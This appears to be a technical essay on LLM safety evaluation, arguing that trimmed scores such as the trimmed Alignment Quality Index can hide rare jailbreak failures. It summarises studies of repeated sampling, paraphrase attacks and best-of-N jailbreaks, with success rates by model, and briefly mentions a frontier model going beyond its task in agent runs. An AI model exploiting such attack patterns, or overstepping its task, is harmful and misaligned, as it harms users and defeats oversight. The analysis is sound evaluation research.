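A small centre-based XBI means that the groups are well separated, but a small pair-distance XBI means that at least one unsafe output is almost indistinguishable from a safe one. The AQI formulas still treat a small XBI as good. If an evaluator uses the pair-distance version in these formulas unchanged, an unsafe output that moves into the safe group improves that part of the index.

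In the example, suppose the closest safe and unsafe outputs start at a squared distance of 0.80, and one unsafe output then moves to within 0.10 of a safe one. The calculations here and below omit the cosine term for simplicity. The geometric mean with equal weights rises by about 34%, even though the same output lowers CHI. The weighted sum still falls by about 8%, but only because CHI is so much larger than the other term.

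The pair-distance version also depends on the scale of the representations. Doubling every coordinate multiplies a squared distance by four but leaves the centre-based XBI unchanged, because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Borah and colleagues normalise the representations at each layer, which may reduce this problem.

Their software may use a consistent version that the appendix describes badly. But neither definition accounts for the published table. A larger random batch has more pairs to choose from, so its smallest distance should on average be smaller or equal, but the XBI column rises.

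### What a far-off output can do

Borah and colleagues justify trimming by pointing out that adversarial decoding can produce outputs "far from the safe cluster mean", which they expect to bias XBI even when most outputs remain well separated. They are right to worry about this for the centre-based version.

Suppose one unsafe output moves a very large distance R away from everything else. The centre of the unsafe group follows it by R/m, so the squared distance between the two centres approaches R²/m². The scatter of the unsafe group approaches R²(m − 1)/m, which is much larger. Dividing the scatter by (n + m) times the squared distance between the centres makes R cancel, leaving

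XBI → m(m − 1) / (n + m)

For 64 safe and 64 unsafe outputs, the limit is 31.5, compared with 0.088 in the example, and CHI falls to exactly 1. A single output can therefore make two cleanly separated groups score as badly mixed.

The output can have a large effect even at a finite distance. If it lies off to one side, ten times as far from its group as the two groups are from each other, XBI rises from 0.088 to about 0.84 and CHI falls from 357 to about 38. Normalisation may prevent some of this. For instance, if it scales every representation to length 1, no two points can be more than 2 apart.

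The argument fails for the pair-distance version. An unsafe output that moves far away adds 64 large distances to the list, which can't lower its minimum. The minimum could rise if that output had been part of the closest pair. It could fall only if a stray safe output were also far away and close to the unsafe one.

Borah and colleagues write in the same appendix that XBI, unlike CHI, is sensitive to extreme pairs, which is true of the pair-distance version of XBI. In their list of limitations, they warn that a single extreme output can distort the centres and damage both CHI and XBI, which is true of the centre-based version. The reason given for the trimming rule is the distortion of the centres, but the rule addresses the sensitivity to extreme pairs.

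### What the 5% cut discards

The trimmed version replaces the minimum with a quantile:

trimmed XBI = the 5% quantile of [squared distance + λ(1 − cosine)] over all safe-unsafe pairs

This formula ignores the closest 5% of pairs and reports the distance between the next closest pair. The most distant pairs affect the result only by adding to the total number of pairs.

The accompanying text is inconsistent about which distances the cut removes. In one sentence, Borah and colleagues write that it discards the "top outlier distances", which would normally mean the largest. Removing the largest 5% before taking the minimum would leave the minimum unchanged, so under this reading the cut would have no effect. In a figure caption, they describe the discarded items as the top 5% of "unsafe boundary encroachments". That agrees with the formula, since an encroachment is an unsafe output that is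 too close to the safe group.

They also expect successful jailbreaks to cause encroachments. (A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training.) In their plots of a Llama 3 model, unsafe outputs produced by jailbreaks moved in among the safe ones, and they present this as a hidden failure that refusal rates miss. In Appendix B, they recommend XBI for detecting jailbreaks because it penalises "even a small number of unsafe completions that intrude close to safe ones". Ignoring the closest 5% of pairs removes that advantage.

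Some of the closest pairs may come from judge errors, since a harmless answer labelled unsafe will probably lie among the safe ones. The quantile treats these pairs the same way as pairs that come from real jailbreaks.

A trim designed to remove far-off outputs would work differently. In their list of limitations, Borah and colleagues suggest clustering methods that leave out outlying points, but these could still remove the wrong outputs. In the example, a typical unsafe output has a squared distance of 0.075 from the centre of the unsafe group, compared with about 0.93 for an unsafe output among the safe ones. A rule that removes the outputs farthest from their own group's centre would therefore remove jailbreaks first. To keep them, the rule would have to remove only outputs that are far from both groups.

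### How many intruders can disappear?

Borah and colleagues recommend at least 64 safe and 64 unsafe outputs. That minimum gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, 5% of which is 204.8. Under a common convention, the trimmed XBI is the 205th smallest distance, with 204 pairs below it.

If an unsafe output lies inside the safe group and is close to all 64 safe outputs, it produces 64 unusually short distances. Three such outputs produce 192, or 4.7% of the pairs, which is few enough for trimming to remove them all. Four produce 256, or 6.3%, so some remain after trimming.

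Suppose the ordinary squared distances between the groups in the earlier example are spread evenly from 0.80 to 1.20, and the distances between intruders and safe outputs are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.20.

| Intruders | Short distances | Smallest distance | 5% quantile | Centre-based XBI | CHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 357 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.10 | 0.814 | 0.099 | 318 |
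| 2 | 128 | 0.10 | 0.808 | 0.110 | 286 |
| 3 | 192 | 0.10 | 0.801 | 0.122 | 259 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.134 | 236 |

The smallest distance drops with the first intruder and then stays the same. The 5% quantile falls by only about 2% over the first three, which an evaluator could easily attribute to chance. It then collapses with the fourth, as its breakdown point predicts.

More intruders can go undetected if each is close to only some of the safe outputs. This seems likely in practice, because Borah and colleagues recommend mixing at least three kinds of prompt. A harmful answer disguised as a short story, for example, might resemble only the safe stories. If each intruder is close to ten safe outputs, twenty intruders, nearly a third of the 64 unsafe outputs, produce 200 short distances, and trimming removes them all. In the extreme case, each of the 64 unsafe outputs could be very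 close to three safe outputs, producing 192 short distances, and the trimmed score could still look normal.

A larger test doesn't solve the problem. Trimming removes the intruders' short distances as long as the share of unsafe outputs that are intruders, multiplied by the share of safe outputs that each is close to, is below 5%. With 640 outputs in each group, trimming would still remove the short distances of 31 intruders, even if each were close to every safe output.

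They would still affect the complete index, because the trimming applies only to XBI, not to CHI. In the table, CHI falls by 27% when three intruders appear. But it would fall by the same amount if the whole unsafe group moved about 15% closer to the safe one and no output crossed over. An evaluator who saw only the lower CHI couldn't tell which had happened. The untrimmed smallest distance could have distinguished the two cases, if the evaluator read it in the right direction.

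CHI also becomes less useful as failures become rarer. With 1,000 outputs in each group and one intruder, the centre-based XBI rises by only 0.8%, and CHI falls by the same proportion. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that rare but catastrophic jailbreaks may barely change the shape of the groups, so that the index gives them too little weight. They describe AQI as most sensitive to systematic changes in a model.

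### How good is the evidence for trimming?

Borah and colleagues report that the 5% cut reduces the variance of AQI by 40–65% on samples "contaminated" with ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. The standard deviation therefore falls by about 23–41%. Some reduction is plausible, because a quantile of 4,096 distances usually varies less than their minimum.

The claim is one sentence long. Appendix G gives no table for it and doesn't specify the model, the number of runs or the amount of contamination. The figure on trimming instead shows the volatility of XBI under adversarial decoding.

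A lower variance could also come from a change of scale. The 5% quantile is at least as large as the minimum, so trimming raises XBI, which lowers AQI. In the geometric mean with equal weights, adding a constant c to XBI multiplies every AQI value by exp(−c/2) and the variance by exp(−c). A constant of 0.51 would cut the variance by 40%, and one of 1.05 would cut it by 65%, but the scores would be no less noisy relative to their average. The appendix does not report the average alongside the variance, which would show how much of the reduction came from this effect.

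Larger batches may be a safer way to get a similar gain. In the published table of batch sizes, going from 64 to 128 outputs per group cuts the reported variance from 5.8% to 3.1%, a 47% reduction, without discarding any pairs. The comparison isn't exact, since the contaminated samples may behave differently. The extra processing time appears small. Borah and colleagues write that a batch of 256 outputs takes under two seconds to process on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Generating the additional outputs would take longer than processing them.

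It is also unclear how much instability there was to remove. In another experiment, the researchers generated 20 outputs for each of 100 safety-critical prompts at several temperatures. When the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, a score based on GPT-4's judgments fell from 0.82 to 0.42, but AQI fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. The researchers attribute this stability to calculating the index before the model chooses its words. But each point represents a prompt together with its response, so a different response can produce a different point. Trimming would have no decoding outliers to remove if the index were independent of decoding.

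In Appendix G, Borah and colleagues don't test whether the trimmed score can still detect jailbreaks. They did test AQI on 200 pairs of ordinary and jailbreak prompts, but they don't mention trimming in that experiment. AQI fell from 0.91 to 0.34 for the small model TinyLLaMA and from 0.91 to 0.73 for LLaMA-65B. The starting values are odd because all five models scored exactly 0.91 on the ordinary prompts, while in a separate test of reworded prompts TinyLLaMA began at 0.58 and LLaMA-65B at 0.81.

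Repeating that test with trimming would not show whether the trimmed score misses a small number of failures, because the test compared a full set of ordinary prompts with a full set of jailbreaks. If most of the unsafe outputs move into the safe group, they produce far more than 5% of the pairs, and the trimmed score will change. To test what happens when only a few move, an evaluator could add jailbroken outputs one at a time to an otherwise ordinary batch of 64 and record when the trimmed and untrimmed scores first change.

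## How many real failures can a trimmed score hide?

Trimming can remove three jailbroken outputs in a group of 64 from the Alignment Quality Index, and any trimmed score can hide failures this way. A method that can exclude a given share of wrong scores can also exclude the same share of real failures, because it uses only the scores, and a mistaken 1.0 is the same number as a correct 1.0.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. It complies with a harmful request in 40 of them, and the judge correctly scores each 1.0. The other 960 are refusals that each score 0.05. The table compares this model with one that never fails, one that fails 60 times, and one that never complies but refuses so clumsily that every output scores 0.10.

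| Summary | No failures | 40 failures | 60 failures | Every output 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.10 |
| 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.10 |
| Capped mean, 5% at each end | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.107 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A 5% trim removes the 50 highest of 1,000 scores, so it can hide up to 50 failures. With 40 failures, the quantile, the trimmed mean and the capped mean are the same as they would be with none.

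Past that breakdown point, the quantile and the capped mean jump, but the trimmed mean hardly moves. The quantile is the 950th score in ascending order, which becomes 1.0 at the 51st failure. The capped mean jumps because its upper limit is now 1.0, so it no longer lowers any scores. The trimmed mean still discards 50 of the 60 failures and averages the other ten with 890 refusals, which gives 0.061. A model that never failed but refused a little less cleanly could get the same result.

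The limit of 50 applies to the failures in one test, so the model's true failure rate can be somewhat higher than that limit implies. A model that fails 6% of the time will produce 50 or fewer failures in about one in ten such tests. In those tests, its trimmed mean will match that of a model that never fails.

### Why a robust score has to be blind

If the model had refused all 1,000 requests but the judge had misread 40 of the refusals as compliance, the evaluator would have received the same list as before, with 40 scores of 1.0 and 960 of 0.05. A formula that uses only the scores must give the same result in both cases, so if it corrects for the judge's 40 mistakes here, it also erases the 40 real failures in the earlier case.

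Researchers in finance have argued about this problem for years, because a bank's rare large losses are the ones that can ruin it. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) used 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio to compare the 99% quantile, which banks call value at risk, with the expected shortfall, here the average of the worst 1% of losses. The two started close together, at $8.9 million and $9.3 million.

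The researchers then added one more loss and varied its size. Beyond a certain size, the quantile stopped changing, while the expected shortfall kept rising; an extra loss of $20 million would raise it by roughly 12%. Cont and colleagues consider the quantile's limited response an advantage. That seems right if the $20 million is a data-entry error, but much less so if the portfolio could really lose that much.

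Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, accept that stability is useful, since a bank may have to change the capital it sets aside whenever the estimate changes. But they object to the classical definition of robustness, under which moving a very small share of the losses counts as a small change, however far they move. Two portfolios can therefore count as nearly identical while their extreme losses are completely different. A measure that gives them similar values must be essentially insensitive to extreme losses, and they cite the financial crisis as evidence of how badly this can underestimate risk.

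Even the ordinary mean fails the classical test when losses have no limit, but harm scores are limited, which weakens the case for trimming them. On a 0 to 1 scale, 40 wrong scores among 1,000 can move the mean by at most 0.04. An evaluator who trims such scores loses sight of real failures to gain protection that the scale already partly provides. Trimming is more useful for pairwise distances, which have no such limit, although it hides just as large a share of them.

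Banks also have a stronger reason than AI evaluators to use robust methods. In *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010) study losses from events such as fraud, rogue trading and natural disasters. They argue that five freak losses among 5,000 can make an estimate of the 99.9% quantile meaningless, and that no one can reliably tell whether an enormous loss was a freak event or could happen again. A bank can't repeat an event like the collapse of Barings to check, but an evaluator can usually send the same prompt again to see whether a failure recurs.

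Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "outlier". *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) uses it to mean unexpected large losses rather than contaminated data, so a measure that ignores outliers in this sense leaves out real losses.

### When the extremes belong to a small group

Machine-learning researchers have the same difficulty with training data. A high loss on an example means that the model fits it badly. Someone may have labelled the example wrongly, in which case it should be removed. But the example may also belong to a small group that the model handles poorly, such as harmless comments mentioning an identity that people often abuse online, and those examples need more weight.

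*DORO* (2021) argues for discarding outliers. It studies training that concentrates on the data the model fits worst, where errors are also more common. When the researchers removed the 200 examples with the highest loss from COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, training became more accurate and stable. But they chose those examples by loss alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that the 200 were errors.

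In *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) object that this approach assumes errors have higher losses than minority examples. Where that is false, it discards minority examples. Their method instead calculates how the model would have to change to fit each example better. Examples from the same group tend to require similar changes and form a cluster, while errors tend to fall outside the clusters.

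On a standard set of bird photographs, clustering by these changes recovered the true groups with a score of 0.72 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Clustering by image features scored 0.39 at best. The result doesn't transfer directly to harm scores, but an evaluator also needs something besides the score, usually the text of the output, to separate errors from real failures.

Trimming can remove a small group from a safety test in the same way. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 test prompts are in Welsh and the model complies with every one. A 5% trim removes all 30 failures, so the published score doesn't show that the model has no working safeguards in Welsh.

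### A failing model can rank as the safer one

In the table, the model with 40 failures scores better than the clumsy but harmless one on the mean (0.088 against 0.10), and better still on the quantile, the trimmed mean and the capped mean (all 0.05 against 0.10). Only the maximum ranks the harmless model first, but it would be the same for one failure as for a thousand.

The mean ranks the models in the wrong order because of how the scale weights the two kinds of fault. Each compliant answer adds 0.95 to the total and each clumsy refusal adds 0.05, so 19 clumsy refusals count as much as one set of bomb-making instructions. An evaluator who disagrees with that weighting can change it, for example by counting every score above 0.5 as a failure. This gives failure rates of 4% and 0% and puts the models in the right order. Trimming 5% from these new scores would bring both rates to zero and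 hide the difference again.

The summaries also differ in how many failures it takes to reverse the ranking. The quantile ranks the failing model below the harmless one at 51 failures, and the mean does so at 53. The trimmed mean does so only at 98 failures, nearly one output in ten.

*Robustness regions for measures of risk aggregation* describes a general trade-off of this kind in finance, where strict requirements on how well a measure distinguishes between risks can make it less robust. The number of outputs sampled can also change how models rank. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that two models swapped places in the ranking at about 1,000 outputs per query.

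### Trimming by prompt and trimming overall

Which failures a trim hides also depends on where the evaluator applies it. Suppose every prompt in a test has a 2% chance of producing a harmful output, and the evaluator samples each prompt 20 times. About 33% of prompts will show at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the evaluator drops the worst output for each prompt, only prompts with at least two failures will still show one, and the share falls to about 6%.

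The 33%, more than five times the trimmed figure, is also the chance that an attacker who sends one of these prompts 20 times will get at least one harmful answer, assuming independent attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues that safety guarantees should account for this cumulative risk.

With 100 such prompts, the test contains 2,000 outputs and about 40 failures. The evaluator could discard 100 outputs, or 5%, in at least three ways. The table shows how many failures remain after each. The last column is for a different model, which also fails 40 times, but only on two prompts, both of which it fails on every attempt.

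| What the evaluator removes | Failures left, all prompts equally risky | Failures left, two prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 worst outputs overall | 0 | 0 |
| The worst output for each prompt | about 7 | 38 |
| All outputs for the five worst prompts | about 30 | 0 |

Trimming overall hides all the failures in both cases. Trimming within each prompt hides most of the scattered failures but reveals the two broken prompts. Dropping whole prompts hides the two broken prompts but reveals most of the scattered failures. Real results can be closer to either pattern, as they were for the coding and computer-use attacks on Claude Opus 5.

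Taking the most common result for each prompt is a much heavier trim. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each at various temperatures. A judge labelled every output as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. To estimate how many samples an evaluator needs, Larsen treated the most common of each prompt's 20 labels from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the ground truth. A single output matched that label 92.5% of the time, and the most common label among three outputs matched it 95.1% of the time.

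The standard itself hides failures. One of Larsen's examples, a request for a copyrighted passage, produced ten refusals, seven partial answers and three compliant ones. Its official label is "refusal", so an evaluator who drew one of the three compliant answers would be counted as wrong. An evaluator who draws more samples is more likely to match the label, and the compliant answers are less likely to affect the result.

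Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model in which the model complied at least once, and calculates that 69% of these would yield a compliant answer within five queries on average. By the same calculation, the other 31% complied in fewer than one output in five. Compliance can never be the most common label at that rate, so a score based on the most common label hides these failures, even though an attacker who kept querying would still get a compliant answer.

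The choice of unit also matters, because parts that look safe separately can be unsafe together. Cont and colleagues prove that robustness conflicts with subadditivity, the requirement that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. For a language model, the portfolio might be a task that takes two outputs, each with an independent 4% chance of failure. The 95% quantile of the harm score is 0.05 for each output, which gives a sum of 0.10. But 7.8% of tasks contain at least one failure, so the 95% quantile of total harm per task is 1.05.

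### What a hidden share means at a million queries a day

If a model failed on 4% of all queries, it would fail 40,000 times in a million queries a day, yet the trimmed mean of a 1,000-output test would usually show no failures. The real number would normally be much smaller, because harmful requests make up most of a safety test but a much smaller share of everyday use. If one query in a hundred were harmful and the model failed on 4% of those, it would fail about 400 times a day.

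A much rarer failure, occurring once in 10,000 queries, still happens about 100 times a day if the model answers a million queries a day. A test of 1,000 outputs drawn from the same mix of queries has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, so it would usually miss the problem even without trimming. When a failure does appear in the test, trimming removes it.

Angell and colleagues calculate that at a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million still produces an average of one harmful output daily. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.) They note that people now query language models billions of times a day, and warn that tests with few samples can give a false sense of security.

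Testing more outputs makes rare failures more likely to appear, but with a fixed 5% trim, failures this rare won't affect the score however large the test is. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, an evaluator who tests 30,000 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ten million outputs would contain about 1,000 such failures, but the trim would remove the 500,000 highest scores.

Ignoring some extreme outputs can be reasonable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that deliberately searching for bad behaviour can turn up examples too rare to occur in practice. Scoring a model by its maximum would give such an example full weight. But whether a failure is too rare to matter depends on its probability and on how many people will use the model. A fixed trim doesn't adjust for either, so it removes a one-in-a-billion failure and a one-in-thirty failure alike.

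### Is a trimmed score good enough for tracking versions?

Someone who uses a trimmed score might reply that it is meant to show whether a new version of a model is better or worse than the last one, not to certify the model as safe. A steady score is more useful for that comparison than one that includes the outliers.

Trimming is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a new version refuses a little less cleanly, so ordinary scores rise from 0.05 to 0.06 while the failure rate stays at 4%. In tests of 1,000 outputs, chance variation in the number of failures gives the mean a standard deviation of about 0.006. The difference between the means of two tests then has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so a rise of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. The trimmed mean rises from 0.05 to 0.06 with very little noise, because the trim usually removes all the failures.

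The defence depends on ordinary and rare behaviour getting worse together. That is plausible when a change in training weakens refusals in general, but not when the new version adds only rare failures. It might now obey one unusual phrase, for instance, or have a new tool that lets it do harm in a way few test prompts trigger. If failures rise from 5 to 45 in 1,000, the trimmed mean and the 95% quantile both stay at 0.05, while the ordinary mean rises from 0.055 to 0.093, far more than chance would explain.

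A trimmed score can even improve when failures increase like this. If the same version also refuses more politely, so that its ordinary scores fall from 0.05 to 0.04, the trimmed mean improves by 20% while failures increase ninefold. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the lowest trimmed mean would choose it. Over several rounds of such choices, failures could reach the number the trim removes without the trimmed score ever getting worse. The quantile would first show the problem at the 51st failure, when it would jump to 1.0.

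The defence also depends on people using the score only for tracking. Borah and colleagues recommend trimming the Alignment Quality Index partly because the untrimmed version can "overreact" to outliers, a sensible concern when monitoring a model over time. But they recommend the same procedure for "deployment-grade evaluations", which are used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Elsewhere, they prefer a geometric mean to a simple average because averaging can mask outliers.

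A developer can check the assumption that the trimmed mean tracks the number of failures by comparing how the two changed across past versions. If they usually moved together, the trimmed mean is a reasonable early signal of general decline. It is much weaker evidence about a version that may fail in a new way.

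## Do language models fail rarely enough for trimming to matter?

Cutting the worst 5% of outputs can hide every failure only if no more than about 5% of outputs are failures. The failure rate depends on the model and on what the evaluator asks of it. Small open models seem to fail far less often than 5% of the time on many plainly harmful requests. But one of these models fails on more than a third of attempts under an automated attack, and in one agent evaluation a frontier model went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs.

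### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues tested five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 such requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of test prompts. One was for instructions on writing a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. The researchers sent each request to each model 10,000 times at temperature 1, with the same wording and no jailbreaks, which gave 3.13 million outputs per model.

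An automated judge scored every output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted outputs scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they generated a single output for each request at temperature zero.

| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one output at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
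| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This is a rise from one request to about 56 for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, and from five to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The last column counts a request that failed once in 10,000 outputs the same as one that failed 9,000 times, but when the first failures appeared gives some idea of how rare they were. Llama-3.1-8B had harmful outputs on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 outputs per request, after which it had them on more. Qwen finished at 63.9%, so Llama can't have been above that figure before then, yet it finished at 74.0%. So for at least a tenth of the requests, Llama must have produced about 1,000 safe outputs before its first harmful one. A request that fails 5% of the time would almost never do that, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would do it less than once in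 a hundred tries.

Dropping the worst 5% of the outputs for each request would remove up to 500 harmful outputs per request and make all of these requests look perfectly safe.

The effect of pooling all the outputs and cutting 5% of the total is harder to predict. Olmo's average failure rate could be as low as 0.002%, if each of the 56 requests failed once, or as high as 17.9%, if each failed every time. The results at temperature zero suggest that the true rate is nearer the low end, because a request that usually fails would probably fail at temperature zero too. By the same reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B may well fail on more than 5% of its outputs, in which case some of its failures would remain after the cut.

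All five models are small by current standards, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the tests used single questions without extended reasoning or tools. The counts also depend on one automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have failed at least once. Olmo's much lower count suggests that the judge was not wrong that often on Olmo's outputs, but it may have been on another model's.

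### Small changes in wording

A failure that is rare for one wording of a request can be common for another. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to get around the models' safeguards. (Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity.) They then estimated the probability of a harmful output for each wording, using importance sampling to measure probabilities too small for ordinary repeated sampling.

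One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer about 0.02% of the time to the original wording and 45% of the time to the worst of 25 rewordings. For Phi-4, the estimates rose from about one in a million to 19%. A typical rewording would make less difference, but the rewordings resemble the ways ordinary users might phrase the same question.

Cutting the worst 5% of Qwen's outputs would remove every failure on the original wording, but would only lower the failure rate on the most harmful rewording from 45% to 42%. An evaluator who tested only the original could reasonably conclude that failures were too rare to matter, which would be badly wrong for users who phrased the question differently.

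Some kinds of failure are also more common than others. Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but leading questions, 20 designed to invite flattery or agreement and 20 to invite made-up facts. Both models were much less likely to flatter than to make things up, so trimming that hid the flattery might not hide the made-up facts.

### Harm scores under attack

An attacker would try to make failures more common. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran five published automated attacks against four open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They used the first 100 requests from another public test set, HarmBench, and drew many outputs at each stage of an attack. The judge scored each output's harm from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a success for the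 attacker.

The harm scores fell into two or three clusters. Refusals scored below 0.1, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant scored roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and harmful answers scored above 0.5. As the most effective attack progressed, refusals became less common, but the other answers became hardly any more harmful.

This matters for trimming because the highest scores form a separate cluster, rather than a thin tail that stretches a little further under attack. That cluster can grow until trimming a fixed fraction of scores no longer hides it.

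The next table gives the success rates of that attack. The fourth column shows the success rate that fifty independent attempts would have if every request were equally risky. The last column shows the failure rate that would remain after trimming 5% of all outputs, if the one-attempt rate held for all of them.

| Model | One attempt | Fifty attempts | Fifty attempts, all requests equally risky | Left after a 5% cut |
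|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | almost 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | almost 100% | 16% |
| Llama 2 7B, with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, with a defence called circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 64% | 0% |

The two ordinary models fail far too often for trimming to remove all their failures. Trimming does remove all the failures of the two specially protected models, although an attacker with fifty attempts could get a harmful answer from one of them on about half the requests. The protected models' one-attempt failure rates are uncertain, because a rate of 2% means only two failures in 100 requests. Their true rates could be above 5%, but trimming would still remove most of their failures.

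The gap between the third and fourth columns suggests that failures cluster on certain requests, as the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol probably did. The clustering seems strongest in the model with circuit breakers, where a few requests probably account for most of the failures.

Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt but less safe with fifty. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's greater tendency to produce rare but severe outputs. Trimming 5% of the scores wouldn't hide the failures in this case, but Gemma would still look misleadingly safer, at 16% compared with Llama's 34%.

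Beyer and colleagues also sampled from Llama 3.1 8B without any attack. The model gave at least one harmful output for 46% of the requests within 50 attempts and for 65% within 1,000. Those figures seem high beside the 74% that Angell and colleagues found after 10,000 attempts, but the two teams used different requests, and Beyer and colleagues set a lower threshold for harm. How rare failures appear therefore depends partly on the evaluator's threshold. Sampling produced harmful outputs most often at a temperature of about 1 and much less often above that, because the outputs became incoherent.

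### How risk grows with more attempts

An attacker who can make thousands of attempts cares less about the average failure rate than about how many requests produce a harmful output at least once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this number grows with more attempts. The study used 159 HarmBench requests, three attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. Across the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, between 72% and 100% of the requests produced a harmful output within 1,000 attempts.

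Suppose a single attempt on a given request succeeds with probability θ. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ. Since θ differs between requests, Feng and colleagues describe its spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Averaging (1 − θ)ᴺ over this distribution gives, for large N:

share of requests with at least one success ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

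Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fraction in square brackets doesn't depend on N, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests that have never failed by 10^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so this share shrinks slowly. Feng and colleagues found that α was often below 1.

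They tested their estimation method on simulated data with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average success probability of 9.1%. The table compares that case with one in which every request has a 9.1% probability of success.

| Attempts per request | Requests that fail at least once, equal risk | Requests that fail at least once, varied risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
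| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% |

In the varied case, a 5% cut across all the outputs would leave many failures, because the average failure rate is above 5%. If the 5% were instead cut within each request, about 55% of the requests would usually look perfectly safe with enough samples, because their probability of producing a harmful output is below 5%. Yet about four in five of those requests would produce a harmful output within 1,000 attempts.

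The formula assumes independent attempts and a particular spread of risk, but it predicted real results fairly well. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated the share of requests that would fail within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed failure rate, had an average error of 12.04 points, partly because it treats a request with no failures in 100 attempts as if it could never fail. Dropping the five worst outputs for each request before making the estimate would extend this mistake to requests with up to five failures.

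Attacks also differ in how quickly they gain from repetition. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes the text was less effective than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 93% of requests and the attack model on 75%, according to one of the judges. An evaluator who trims rare successes may therefore also misjudge which attack deserves the most attention.

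### Are distant points failures or noise?

For a pairwise-distance score, the effect of trimming depends on where failures lie as well as how often they happen. Removing outlying points does little harm if they are mostly noise, but it could hide important failures if models behave worse at those points.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, found some evidence that distance is associated with poor answers. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 ordinary requests, each with ten paraphrases that people had checked for meaning. A reward model, trained to predict how good an answer is, scored each response on a mix of qualities including helpfulness, length and safety. Across versions of the same request, the best score could be twice the worst.

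They represented each prompt by the model's activations at the prompt's last token, halfway through the model's 40 layers, and measured the straight-line distances between prompts. On average, the paraphrase with the worst response was farther from the original prompt than two paraphrases were from each other. The response tended to deteriorate more when that paraphrase was farther from the original, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match exactly).

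That relationship is modest, since squaring the correlation suggests that distance accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks. The first comparison is also somewhat indirect, because it sets distances from the original against distances between paraphrases. If all ten paraphrases were fairly far from the original but close to each other, even an average one would look distant. It would have been fairer to compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the distances of the other nine from the original.

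The study makes it risky to assume that distant points are just noise. But it provides little direct evidence about safety, because the reward combined many qualities, and a low score could mean that an answer was unhelpful or too long. It also measured distances between prompts, while an evaluation would usually trim distances between outputs or between prompts combined with outputs. The trimming formula for the Alignment Quality Index removes unusually close pairs, so a link between distance and poor answers would be relevant to the reason its developers gave for trimming, but not to the pairs they discard.

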